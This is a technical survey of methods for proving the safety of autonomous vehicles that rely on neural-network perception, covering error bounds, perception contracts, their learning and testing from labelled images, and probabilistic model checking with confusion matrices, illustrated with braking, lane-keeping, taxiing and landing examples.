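Suppose R is 0.25 m² in clear weather. The most accurate choice is then K = 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.20 m², while K = 0.5 gives 0.31 m². If rain raises R to 4 m², the variance becomes 2.6 m² for K = 0.8 but only 1.25 m² for K = 0.5. The estimator with K = 0.8 relies more heavily on the camera, so its variance increases more when the camera gets worse.

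Al Makdah and colleagues prove a general trade-off between an estimator's accuracy and its sensitivity, defined as the rate at which its mean squared error grows with the measurement noise. The lowest achievable sensitivity strictly decreases as one accepts a larger error under nominal noise. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, is at one end of this trade-off, with the highest accuracy and the highest sensitivity. In a simulated tracking task, a controller with a Kalman filter followed its path better than one with a robust filter under nominal noise, but worse when the noise variance was 25 times as large. The same pattern appeared with perception errors from clear and rainy scenes in CARLA, where the most accurate of six estimators was also the most sensitive.

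The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only average errors and estimators with a fixed weight. An estimator that recognises rain could give the camera less weight. The theorem does not show that a more accurate neural network must be more fragile. But it does mean that an ε measured in clear weather can be a poor predictor of the ε in rain, especially after someone has tuned the estimator to make the clear-weather ε small.

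### Where the number comes from

All these proofs take ε, or something that determines it, as given. The sources obtain it in quite different ways:

- Dean, Matni and colleagues estimate the growth rate S from the steepest change in error among densely sampled points near the training data. To turn this into a true upper bound, they need a second constant that limits how abruptly the error can change between samples, and that constant is also unknown.
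- Dean, Taylor and colleagues assumed ε = 0.2 for a simulated Segway whose position and tilt came from camera images. The largest error in the run with their filter was 0.201. The Segway stayed safe, but its error had exceeded the bound that the filter assumed.
- Lin and colleagues read their bounds for the aircraft off a test set. If the errors in operation resemble the test errors, 0.32% of them lie outside the bound, which at ten images a second is about one every half minute.
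- Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, use a network verifier during operation to bound how far an attacker's changes to the pixels can shift the estimate. They then add a bound on the network's ordinary error, which they assume engineers have established by calibration after training.
- In a test by Rober, Jia and How, a robot dog underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the experimenters added a sideways offset of 15 cm. The learned filter avoided both obstacles in all ten trials, compared with seven out of ten for an ordinary barrier filter. The experimenters had set its error bound to cover both the drift and the offset, which they knew about beforehand.

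None of these methods establishes a bound that the real error can never exceed. More data is of limited help because ε is a maximum and most statistical methods deal with averages. Dean, Matni and colleagues note that resampling the data, a common way to estimate uncertainty, generally does not give reliable estimates of a maximum. They add that measures based on the worst cases would need billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability. Conformal prediction's bounds hold only with a chosen probability, so they do not give a maximum either. Test data also become somewhat less useful when the controller changes, because a new controller takes the vehicle to different places, where the camera records different images.

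The guarantee no longer holds if the guessed error bound ε is too low. If the braking car's engineers assume ε = 2 m but the error can reach 5 m, the estimate can be just above 29 m when the obstacle is 24 m away, so the car does not brake yet. At the next frame the distance is 22 m, and the car hits the obstacle at almost 7 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on.

Guessing a high ε is safe but impractical for the braking car. With ε = 20 m, the threshold is 47 m and the car may stop 42 m short of the obstacle. For a barrier filter, a high guess can leave no action that satisfies the condition, and engineers then have to use a slack variable, which gives up the guarantee. Some filters, such as the one in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), do not need a value for ε in advance. However, that filter protects the original safe set only while the error is small, and very large parameter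 settings make the control erratic. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) adjusts the margin during operation when an image is unlike the training data, so its filter depends on how well it recognises such images.

Engineers often do better to calculate the largest error that the controller can tolerate. The braking car with a threshold of 29 m tolerates an error of 2 m, and Lin and colleagues' analysis of the aircraft gives the corresponding limit for its position and heading errors. This limit depends only on the controller and the dynamics, so engineers can prove it without knowing anything about the network. The limit also gives the perception team a definite requirement to test against.

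## Perception contracts that depend on the state

Distance estimates from a camera usually have larger errors, in metres, for distant obstacles than for near ones. Suppose the braking car's network estimates distances up to 100 m to within 10%. A single bound for all states then has to be 10 m, the largest error in that range, and the braking threshold becomes 25 + 2 + 10 = 37 m. But braking only has to be guaranteed when the obstacle is within 27 m, where the error is at most 2.7 m, so a threshold of 29.7 m is enough. If the estimates are exact, the car stops 10 to 12 m short of the obstacle with the higher threshold and about 3 to 5 m short with the lower one.

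A single bound also has to cover the worst weather and light. Mitra and colleagues note that such a bound works in fairly stable surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more. It also limits errors in both directions equally, although an underestimate never endangers the braking car.

### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract replaces the single bound with a map M, which gives a set M(x) of allowed estimates for each true state x. Let R be an invariant that contains no unsafe state, and let E be a set of environmental conditions. Miao and colleagues require two things of M:

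- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and every e in E.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R for every x in R and every y in M(x).

Only conformance involves the camera and network (h), and only correctness involves the controller and dynamics (g and f).

For the braking car, let M(x) contain all estimates between 0.9 × d and 1.1 × d, and let R contain the states with d ≥ v²/16 and speeds up to 20 m/s. With a threshold of 29.7 m, the proof of correctness has two cases, and the car stays in R in both. If the car brakes, d and v²/16 shrink by the same amount, so it can still stop in time. If it does not brake, the estimate is above 29.7 m, so the obstacle is more than 27 m away and will still be more than 25 m away at the next frame, which is enough distance to stop from 20 m/s.

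A contract that allowed 20% errors would not be correct for this threshold, because the network could then estimate 31 m when the obstacle is 26 m away, and the car would brake too late.

### The safety theorem

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves that a system with neural perception is safe if four premises hold. Its definition of a contract requires correctness but not conformance, so conformance is a separate premise.

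| Premise | For the braking car | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The model allows everything that the vehicle and its surroundings can really do | The brakes deliver 8 m/s² and the obstacle stays where it is | Assumption, backed by measurements |
| With perfect perception, the modelled system starts in R and never leaves it, and R contains no unsafe state | A car that acts on the true distance never hits the obstacle | Proof |
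| Correctness | Every estimate within 10% of the true distance keeps the car in R | Proof |
| Conformance | The network's estimates are always within 10% of the true distance | Tests on images with known ground truth |

The proof shows by induction over time steps that the real system always has a matching state in the model, with the same ground truth, and that this state lies in R.

At the start, the vehicle's state matches a model state in R, because the model includes every real starting state and R contains all of the model's starting states. Suppose this holds at some step. By conformance, the network's estimate lies in M(x). By correctness, the controller's response to that estimate keeps the model in R. The model allows everything the vehicle can do, so one of the model's possible next states matches the vehicle's next state, and that state is also in R. By induction, the vehicle's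 state matches a state in R at every step. Since R contains no unsafe state, the real system is always safe.

The assumption about the model is easy to overlook because it does not concern perception. If a wet road reduces the braking to 6 m/s², the car needs 33 m to stop from 20 m/s. With a threshold of 29.7 m, it hits the obstacle even if every estimate is exact. Engineers can allow for this by letting the model's braking rate take any value between 6 and 8 m/s², which requires a higher threshold.

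Even the proof of correctness can have gaps. Astorga and colleagues used the optimisation solver Gurobi to search for an allowed estimate that would take the system out of the invariant. Gurobi approximates functions such as the sine, so it sometimes returned estimates that the contract did not allow. When it returned only disallowed estimates, they accepted the contract, but they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof. AI tools that write formal proofs may make proving correctness easier, but conformance will still have to be tested empirically.

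### The largest contract and the weakest assumption

For a given controller and invariant, the largest correct contract allows every estimate that keeps the system in the invariant for one more step. Every other correct contract is a subset of it.

The braking car's largest contract depends only on whether the obstacle is at least 27 m away. If it is, the contract allows every estimate, because the car can safely wait for one more frame whatever the network estimates. If the obstacle is closer, the contract allows every estimate up to 29.7 m, because all of these make the car brake. An estimate of 5 m is acceptable when the obstacle is 80 m away, since the car would brake unnecessarily but remain safe.

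This contract depends only on the distance, so it has to be safe at every speed that the invariant permits. Suppose the obstacle is 26 m away and the network reports 40 m. At 10 m/s this error is harmless, since the car needs only about 6 m to stop. The contract must still exclude the estimate, because the car might be travelling at 20 m/s. Astorga and colleagues give a similar example from a simulated lane-keeping car. The car was in the rightmost of three lanes and pointed towards the middle one, but the network detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one, so the car did not steer back to the right. This broke the invariant at high speed but not at low speed, so a contract that does not depend on speed has to exclude the estimate.

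For most systems, nobody can write down the largest contract. Its definition refers to every state that shares a given ground truth, and to the sines and arctangents in the vehicle's motion and steering. Astorga and colleagues warn that a reasonable logic may not be able to express it. A solver can still check whether a single estimate belongs to the contract, and they used such checks to label their images as safe or unsafe. They built their own contract by combining simple linear inequalities, which a solver can handle.

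One of their contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the lane's centre and points slightly towards it. Let a be the error in the sideways position, in metres, and b the error in the heading, in radians. Both are positive if the car appears further to the right, or turned further to the right, than it is. The contract allows all estimates with

a + b < 0.163 and b < 0.132

and, in some cases, sums of up to 0.415. It sets no lower limit on either error. If the car appears to be further left than it is, it merely steers back towards the centre more sharply. A fixed bound cannot express such a one-sided requirement.

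Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive the requirements on perception from the controller, without analyzing the perception network. The result, which they call the weakest assumption, specifies which complete runs of true states and estimates are acceptable. In the model, a perception system keeps the vehicle safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

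In their example, an aircraft must stay within 8 m of a taxiway's centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. They divided the sideways position and the heading into three intervals each, giving nine combinations, and modelled the controller and the aircraft as a finite-state machine. They let the network report any of the nine combinations at any time. Their algorithm marks the states in which the aircraft breaks a safety rule as errors, then works backwards and removes every estimate that leads to an error, so that the remaining behaviour is the weakest assumption.

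From this, they extracted a separate requirement for each true state:

| True state of the aircraft | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|
| In the middle, pointing straight ahead | All 9 |
| On the right, pointing straight ahead | 6 of 9 |
| On the right, pointing further right | 3 of 9 |

In the last of these states, the aircraft has to turn left at once, and only three estimates make the controller command that turn. One of them wrongly places the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway, but the controller gives the same command as it would for the true position.

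These requirements for single states have the same form as a perception contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that they are sufficient for safety, but they can be stricter than the weakest assumption, which takes the earlier part of the run into account. In the braking example, an assumption about whole runs could permit the estimate of 40 m if the earlier distances show that the car is moving slowly. The largest contract also depends on the invariant the engineers chose, and is stricter than necessary if that invariant is too small.

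The exactness applies only to a model with a finite grid of positions and headings. The computation scaled well to finer grids, at least for this small system. With 101 position intervals, it took 82 seconds to compute a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates, so that a monitor could use it in operation. The resulting assumption had 301 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709.

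### Relaxing the invariant

An invariant that works with perfect perception may leave no room for any error. Astorga and colleagues encountered this with their lane-keeping car. They measured its deviation from the ideal position as

V = √(offset² + heading error²)

with the offset in metres and the heading error in radians. Their first invariant required that V never increase from one step to the next. With perfect perception the controller can achieve this, because it always knows which way the centre is.

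Now suppose the car is 1 cm to the right of the centre, but the network places it 2 cm to the left. The controller steers slightly to the right, V increases, and the car has broken the rule. No realistic network could avoid this, although the car is in no danger. The relaxed rule is

V at the next step ≤ max(V now, ρ)

where ρ is a constant. While V is below ρ, the car may move away from the centre, as long as V does not exceed ρ.

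Astorga and colleagues set ρ = 1, which does not weaken the safety guarantee. Their cars start up to 1.2 m from the centre and up to 15 degrees off course, so V can be as high as 1.23 at the start. Under either rule, V never exceeds 1.23 afterwards. The car therefore stays within 1.23 m of the centre, and the edge of the lane is 2 m from the centre.

The experiment used 24,144 simulated images, divided into 40 regions by the car's offset and heading. Under the strict rule, the network's estimates were safe for every image in only 22 regions. Relaxing the rule raised this to 30, because the regions near the centre no longer counted as unsafe.

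In the other ten regions, the network really did fail often when the car was far from the centre and pointed away from it, and the controller steered the car off the road. A correct contract for such a region must exclude some estimates that the network is known to produce, so conformance fails there. The theorem therefore does not show that this lane-keeping car is safe from all its starting positions, but it does show which situations the perception engineers need to fix.

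### Proving convergence

Under the relaxed rule, a car could stay 1.2 m from the centre for ever. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, introduced contracts that also guarantee that the system approaches its target. They use a Lyapunov function, which is a measure of deviation, like V above, that keeps falling until the system reaches a target set. A Lyapunov perception contract has the usual conformance condition, but correctness now means that

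rate of change of V ≤ −W(x)

for every estimate in M(x), where W is positive everywhere outside the target set. If both conditions hold, the system's distance from the target set tends to zero. Safety follows if no unsafe state has a V as low as the starting value or the values in the target set, because V cannot rise above both.

The case study is an aircraft that uses a camera to land. According to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, in early 2024 Sierra Nevada was testing safety guarantees based on perception contracts by landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to use the approach on an experimental aeroplane.

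In the study by Li and colleagues, the aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and descends at 10 m/s along a 3-degree slope. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. The goal is to keep the aircraft less than 3.6 m from the intended path. For each true state, the contract allows any estimate within a ball whose centre and radius depend on that state. The centre can differ from the true position, so the contract can allow for an error that is always in the same direction.

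Convergence alone does not guarantee that the aircraft reaches its target in time. Li and colleagues set W to 0.001 outside the target set. For an aircraft that is 4 m off its path and correctly oriented, V is 8 and must fall to 6.48. At the guaranteed rate this would take about 25 minutes, but the landing takes less than four. The real error probably shrinks much faster, but guaranteeing that the aircraft reaches the target set by touchdown would require a larger W.

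Li and colleagues also used the contracts to find an operational design domain. They started with a wide range of conditions and removed the troublesome ones until they could prove that V decreases. They did this for simulated images with varying daylight and sun angle, and for Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. In both cases they found an irregularly shaped domain in which the proof succeeds.

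*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), an earlier safety analysis of the same kind of landing, helps explain the irregular shape. It required the aircraft to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes along its path. On a scale where normal daylight is 1, the analysis removed many conditions with light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed some with nearly normal light and the sun at an angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the runway's key points. But at the same sun angles, light between 0.4 and 0.6 was acceptable because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. A contract that only specified a brightness range would have included the glare conditions and excluded some safe ones.

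In simulation, all 30 landings inside this domain met the requirement, while eight of ten outside it did not. These results support the choice of domain, but the safety theorem does not explain them, because it requires the contract to contain every estimate. The contract contained only 98.6% of the estimates from the 30 successful landings, missing an average of about 14 per landing. In one of these landings, the aircraft left the computed reachable set but stayed within the required boxes.

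The Lyapunov contracts have the same weakness. Their definition requires every estimate to lie within the contract, but the method used to build them only ensures, with high confidence, that a chosen share of estimates does.

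## Learning and refining contracts from labelled images

Engineers can build a perception contract by calculating the largest error at which the system stays safe and then testing whether the network stays within it. They can also measure the network's errors first and then check whether the system stays safe with errors of that size. For example, if a braking threshold of 29.7 m is safe with distance estimates up to 10% too high, engineers can test the network against that limit. Or they might find that 99% of the network's estimates are at most 6% too high, and then check that the threshold is safe with errors of 6%.

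Both approaches use images labelled with ground truth. A contract derived from the safety requirement is correct by construction, but the network may often violate it. Engineers can instead fit a contract to the network's errors. This contract contains most of the errors, but it may be too loose to prove safety.

Păsăreanu and colleagues derived their weakest assumption entirely from the safety requirement. They then calculated how likely two versions of TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that locates a taxiing aircraft, were to violate it, based on how often the network reported each position and heading across 11,108 images. For both versions, the probability approached 100% as the run got longer. The calculation used the form of the assumption that refers only to estimates, which is stricter than necessary, so a violation does not mean that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Still, an assumption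 derived without considering the network can easily be too strict for the network to satisfy.

### Centre from the data, size from the safety requirement

Hsieh and colleagues combine the two approaches. For each true state, their contract allows all estimates within a ball. In the lane-keeping example this is a circle, because an estimate consists of two numbers, the sideways offset and the heading error. The network's behaviour determines the centre of the circle, and the safety requirement determines its radius. The method has three steps:

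1. Divide the states into cells, such as all positions 0.9 to 1.2 m left of the lane's centre with a heading of 12 to 15 degrees.
2. Run the network on labelled images from each cell and fit a linear formula, A × truth + b, to its estimates. This formula gives the centre of the circle. If the network tends to place the car too far to the left, the centre moves left as well.
3. Use a solver to find the unsafe estimate closest to the centre, where "unsafe" means that the controller's response would take the car out of the invariant. The radius is slightly smaller than this distance. If no estimate is unsafe, the contract allows all of them.

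Suppose the braking car's network reads 4% too high on average. For distances from 25 to 27 m, the centre is 1.04 × d, and every estimate above 29.7 m is unsafe. At 27 m the centre is 28.1 m, so the radius can be at most 1.6 m, and this limit applies to the whole cell. If engineers split the cell at 26 m, the nearer half can have a radius of 2.6 m.

Such a contract is correct by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also subtracted the solver's stated error from the radius and checked the result again on C code. This leaves the question of how often the real network stays inside the circles. They define a contract's precision as the share of test images for which it does, and they measured this for each cell on at least 300 images. With N test images and a confidence of 1 − δ,

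true precision ≥ measured precision − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

For 300 images and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.062, so a measured precision of 95% means a true precision of at least 88.8%. That confidence applies to each cell separately. Covering all 160 cells of the finest grid at once with 90% confidence would require a margin of about 0.11.

The lane-keeping images came from the simulator Gazebo and showed roads with two, four and six lanes, in daylight and at dawn. Computing the circle for each cell took 7 to 10 seconds. Precision rose as the cells got smaller, and exceeded 90% in several cells of the finest grid. It also rose when the test images showed only the two-lane road, because the network's errors varied less there.

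All the grids had a patch of very low precision where the car is in the middle of the lane and points straight ahead, which is about the safest state it can be in. The cause is the strict invariant that the deviation must never increase, because almost any error near the lane's centre violates it. The circle's radius shrinks to almost nothing there, and if the network is slightly biased, even the circle's centre can be unsafe, in which case the contract allows no estimate and the precision is zero. The patch disappeared when Hsieh and colleagues used a less strict invariant, which only keeps the deviation below a fixed limit. Precision remained low in states that are actually dangerous, where the car is far from the centre and points further away from it.

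The other case study is a farm robot that drives between two rows of crops 0.76 m apart. It uses a different network, controller and kind of steering. The images showed corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Precision again improved with smaller cells and was low near the corners. This time the patch in the middle was a long band, because offset and heading can cancel out in the robot's measure of deviation. The measure is therefore zero along a whole line of states, and the strict invariant allows no error on that line.

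Hsieh and colleagues also replaced the lane-keeping network with their coarsest contract in 50 simulated drives of three seconds each, picking a random estimate from the circle at every step. On average, the car deviated about as much as it did with the real network. This suggests that the contract models typical behaviour realistically, but an average cannot show whether the network's estimates sometimes fall outside the circle.

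Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading a precision of 90% as a 90% chance that the car stays safe. They drew their test images evenly from each cell and from the listed conditions, but a real car encounters states and conditions in other proportions.

### A learner and a solver in a loop

Circles exclude many harmless estimates because they limit errors equally in all directions. Astorga and colleagues looked for contracts of any shape that include every safe estimate the network made on the training images.

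The method starts with pairs of true and estimated values, which the solver Gurobi labels as safe or unsafe. A learning algorithm then builds a proposed contract in the form of a decision tree, whose yes-or-no questions classify all the pairs correctly. The questions compare sums and differences of the values with constants. Because the tree is learned from a finite number of pairs, it may allow an unsafe estimate that is not among them, so Gurobi searches for one. If it finds one, the learner adds the new pair to its data, labelled as unsafe, and builds another tree. The loop ends when Gurobi finds no more counterexamples.

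One of the resulting trees is the contract described earlier for a car 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre. It usually limits the sum of the position and heading errors to 0.163 and the heading error alone to 0.132. If the sum is between 0.163 and 0.415, the tree accepts the estimate only if the car is far enough to the left, about 1.1 m from the centre when the heading estimate is exact. The larger allowance makes sense because a car 1.1 m to the left whose position estimate is off by 0.3 m still appears well to the left and steers back. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could write such a contract by hand.

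Under the relaxed invariant, 30 of the lane-keeping car's 40 regions contained only safe estimates, and the other ten contained both safe and unsafe ones. For those ten, the aim was a contract that includes all the safe estimates and excludes the unsafe ones. The trees could use either the errors alone or the true and estimated values separately.

| Speed | Values used | Contracts found, safe regions | Contracts found, mixed regions | Average time per safe region |
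|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | Errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 72 s |
| 2.8 m/s | True and estimated values | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 97 s |
| 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | Errors only | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 | 252 s |
| 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | True and estimated values | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 321 s |

The paper's text gives 30 of 30 for the safe regions in the second row, but its tables show 26. The four missing contracts almost certainly exist, because the loop found a contract for each of the 30 regions in the last row, and a contract that is correct for every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s is also correct at 2.8 m/s. So a failure of the loop in a region does not mean the network is unsafe there. For the farm robot, trees that used true and estimated values succeeded in all 14 safe and all 11 mixed regions, while trees that used only the errors succeeded in four of the mixed regions.

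The loop can also end without a proof. Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract when Gurobi returned only spurious counterexamples, which are pairs that the tree already excludes, and they used a second solver, Z3, to identify them. Gurobi may still have missed a real counterexample, so they suggest using more powerful verification tools.

They simulated 800 new 20-second drives to test how well the contracts generalise. They also report a "precision", by which they mean the share of test estimates that the contract correctly classifies as safe or unsafe. With the relaxed invariant, this precision was 99.9% in the safe regions and 80% to 89% in the mixed ones. For the farm robot, it was 100% in the safe regions and 83% to 99% in the mixed ones.

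A correct contract never accepts an unsafe estimate, so its only mistakes are rejecting safe ones. These estimates are harmless in themselves, but each one violates conformance, so the safety theorem no longer applies. The lane-keeping car makes 20 estimates a second, so at an error rate of 0.1% it would leave its contract about once every 50 seconds, even in the regions where the network did best.

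Astorga and colleagues also compared their trees with the circles on the lane-keeping task. The circles took about 5 seconds per region and the trees over 90. On test images from the safe regions, the circles scored 96.4% on average but 71.4% in the worst region, while the trees scored about 99% in their worst region. In the mixed regions, the circles averaged 57% and the trees over 96%. Part of the gap may arise because Astorga and colleagues fitted the circles to images of one road and tested them on three.

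### Splitting the states and removing conditions

*Refining Perception Contracts* starts from the observed errors and excludes the conditions in which they are too large. Its algorithm, DaRePC, takes a set of starting states, a range of environmental conditions and a safety requirement. It alternates between fitting a contract and testing whether it is tight enough.

To fit a contract, the algorithm samples states and conditions, runs the network on the resulting images and fits a formula for the average estimate at each state. It then sets the radius by quantile regression, which finds a curve that lies above a chosen share of the errors. For the landing aircraft, the target was to include 90% of all estimates, so the radius had to cover 91% of the samples to leave a safety margin of one percentage point. The formula that Hsieh and colleagues used for precision also gives the number of samples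 needed. For 99.9% confidence, this is about 34,500, and the study used 40,000.

The algorithm then computes the reachable set of the aircraft under this contract. What it does next depends on the result:

- If the reachable set always stays within the requirement, the starting states pass.
- If the set lies entirely outside the requirement at some point in time, the algorithm stops and returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
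- If the set lies partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states in two, removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, fits a new contract to the remaining data and tries again.

The paper proves that this procedure always ends if the contracts converge to the network's actual behaviour as the range of conditions shrinks, and if the system satisfies or violates the requirement by some margin, however small.

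For the landing aircraft, the algorithm took 12 rounds to find a contract that contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. It also found a set of light conditions in which the aircraft provably meets the requirement as long as every estimate lies within the contract. The rejected conditions included the low-sun glare described earlier, although the algorithm had only the brightness, the sun's angle and the size of the errors to work from.

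When the starting states covered heights of 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm found a counterexample. Since the contract does not contain every estimate, the counterexample could have been false. But the aircraft violated the requirement in all 30 simulated landings from the states and conditions that the algorithm returned.

The paper's other case study is a drone that flies through a series of gates in a laboratory. Its simulator uses a neural radiance field, a network that reconstructs a scene from photographs and can render it from any viewpoint. The drone estimates its position with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses, moves them according to the drone's dynamics and keeps those that fit the latest image. The estimate therefore also depends on earlier images, so the error at a given position depends on how the drone got there, which a map from the present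 state to a set of estimates cannot represent. The study sampled its images along the planned path, so the contract is relevant only to flights close to that path.

For the drone, the conditions were fog and brightness, and its perception was so sensitive to them that the study lowered the target from 90% to 70%. After 23 rounds, the algorithm had narrowed the range to conditions close to clear air and full brightness, with a contract that contained 72.4% of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulated flights in these conditions stayed within the reachable set, whereas 19 of 20 flights in the rejected conditions violated the requirement. The flights went better than the 72.4% figure would suggest, partly because the contract contained 93.6% of the estimates made during the flights. Another reason is probably that the reachable set allows for the worst permitted error at every step, which leaves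 some room for an occasional larger one, although the proof does not cover those larger errors.

The statistics are also a little weaker than they look, because the algorithm fits the contract and measures its conformance on the same samples, while the formula for the margin assumes the contract was fixed before sampling. With 40,000 samples and a simple contract, the difference is probably small. Measuring conformance on a separate set of test images would avoid the problem.

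The algorithm also never rechecks starting states that passed under an earlier contract. The proof for those states still holds only if each new contract lies inside the previous one. This was true in a test with 80,000 samples and up to six rounds of narrowing, but the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee it. Rechecking all the starting states at the end would fix this.

### From sampled images to all images

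All these methods can make a contract correct, at least up to the accuracy of the solver, but conformance still needs empirical validation, as Miao and colleagues wrote in 2026. The value of that validation depends on how many images it uses, where they come from, how accurate their labels are and what conditions they show.

The number of images limits the conformance that can be established, even if the network never fails. If it passes on all of 40,000 independently drawn images, the margin formula gives a conformance of at least 99.07% with 99.9% confidence. When there are no failures, an exact calculation gives a tighter bound of 99.983% at the same confidence, or at most one failure in about 5,800 images. At the braking car's ten frames a second, that could still mean a failure about every ten minutes.

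These figures also apply only to images from the same source. In both case studies of *Refining Perception Contracts*, conformance was higher on simulated flights than on the samples used to fit the contract. It could equally be lower if a vehicle spends most of its time in states where its network performs badly.

The images in the lane-keeping, farm, landing and drone studies all came from simulators. Hsieh and colleagues note that a real vehicle could collect such images at a higher cost. Neural radiance fields and similar techniques make simulated images much more realistic, but *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the soundness of models built on them as an open question. An image can look realistic to a person and still lack the reflections or sensor noise that mislead a network.

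Separating correctness from conformance helps with this problem because the proof of correctness does not depend on whether the images were real. Engineers can learn a contract from simulated images, which are easy to generate, and then test it on real ones. Testing the contract takes far fewer real images than learning it from them would. If 3,000 independently drawn real images contain no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

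A simulator provides the exact ground truth for each image, but on a real road engineers have to measure it. Hsieh and colleagues suggest using GPS, and Astorga and colleagues suggest test sites with additional position sensors. These instruments have errors. Suppose the measured distance to the obstacle can be off by up to 0.5 m and the contract allows estimates up to 1.1 × d. If the label gives 26 m, the true distance may be only 25.5 m, so the test has to reject every estimate above 28.05 m instead of 28.6 m. Unsynchronized clocks also cause errors. If the clocks of the camera and the GPS receiver differ by 0.05 seconds, the label for a car moving at 20 m/s will be off by 1 m.

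An extra margin covers label errors of known size, but a constant error can go undetected. If an instrument's labels are all 1 m too large, and the engineers also used its labels to train the network, the network learns to overestimate every distance by 1 m. The test then shows no error, although the car will brake too late.

Finally, the images show only the conditions that someone thought to include. The lane-keeping study varied road type and time of day, and the published landing analysis varied brightness and sun angle. A wet runway that reflects the sun could cause errors that are absent from the data. *Refining Perception Contracts* acknowledges that its results make sense only if operating conditions have the same distribution as the samples.

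Peper and colleagues propose a way to check whether an error model still applies when conditions change. From data in the original conditions, they calculate an interval for the probability of each possible estimate in each state, and they prove a lower limit on the chance of success that holds for all probabilities within these intervals. They then collect data in the new conditions and calculate how likely it is that the probabilities still lie within the old intervals. That likelihood is their confidence that the old guarantee still holds. The method needs labelled data from the new conditions, so it can check a known change, such as a move to another airport, before the system operates there, but it cannot anticipate conditions that nobody has recorded.

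The method was tested on a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint. The agent has no camera, and its estimates of the waypoint's position contain random errors. In four data sets from the original conditions, the calculated confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten data sets with a large constant shift in the errors, the confidence was zero, and the agent's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

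This perfect separation covers only easy cases. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the old model still applied to them. They also report the median confidence over all states, although they call the lowest confidence of any state the conservative choice. A median can be high even if the model no longer applies in almost half of the states. For the braking car, an overestimate is dangerous only in the last 27 m before the obstacle, and these distances may be a small minority of the model's states.

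## Confusion matrices in probabilistic model checking

A perception contract either allows an error or excludes it, so it cannot express that an error is possible but rare. If the braking car's network misjudges the distance badly in one frame out of twenty, a contract that the network satisfies has to allow that error in every frame, and no controller can keep the car safe if every frame may be that wrong. A confusion matrix records how often each error occurs, so engineers can use it to calculate how likely a crash is, even if they can't prove that one never happens.

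### From counts to a Markov chain

Suppose the braking car's network reports only whether the obstacle is far (more than 30 m away) or near. The car brakes fully at the first report of "near" and keeps braking until it stops. Engineers test the network on 100 images from each distance bin:

| True distance | Reported far | Reported near |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 98 | 2 |
| Near | 5 | 95 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probability α(s, y) that the network reports y when the true state is s. A near obstacle, for example, appears far with probability 0.05. (Some papers list the true classes in columns, in which case one divides by the column totals.) The controller and the dynamics then determine what follows from each report. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

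P(s, s′) = sum of α(s, y) over all reports y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state.

Let the car approach at 20 m/s, with frames at 40, 38, 36 m and so on. The last frame at which it can still brake in time is the one at 26 m. The crash probability follows by working backwards:

- At 26 m, the car crashes if the network reports "far", so the probability is 0.05.
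- At 28 m, this takes two wrong reports: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.
- At 30 m, it takes three: 0.000125.
- Each of the five frames from 32 to 40 m multiplies the figure by 0.98, the chance that the car does not brake early. At 40 m, the probability is 0.000113.

The car therefore crashes in about one in 8,850 approaches and brakes earlier than necessary in 9.6% of approaches. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do the same calculation for much larger chains and for requirements written in temporal logic.

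Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if errors in successive frames are independent. The calculation also assumes that the 5% error rate applies throughout the near bin. If most of the test images show obstacles at 5 to 20 m, and the network fails to recognise 20% of obstacles between 26 and 30 m as near, the true crash probability is 64 times the calculated value.

### The taxiing aircraft

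*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applied this method to TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft's network. The study divided the position into five intervals and the heading into three, and built one matrix for each from the 11,108 test images. This is the matrix for the heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
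| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The network reported the correct heading for 70% of the images and the correct position for 62%. In the published model, these errors can lead to a failure in two steps. An aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead makes an unnecessary right turn with a probability of 27%, mainly because the network often reports a straight heading as left. This puts the aircraft to the right of the centreline and pointing right. From there, the controller turns it further right with a probability of 3.7%, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. The chance of breaking this limit within two steps is therefore about 1%.

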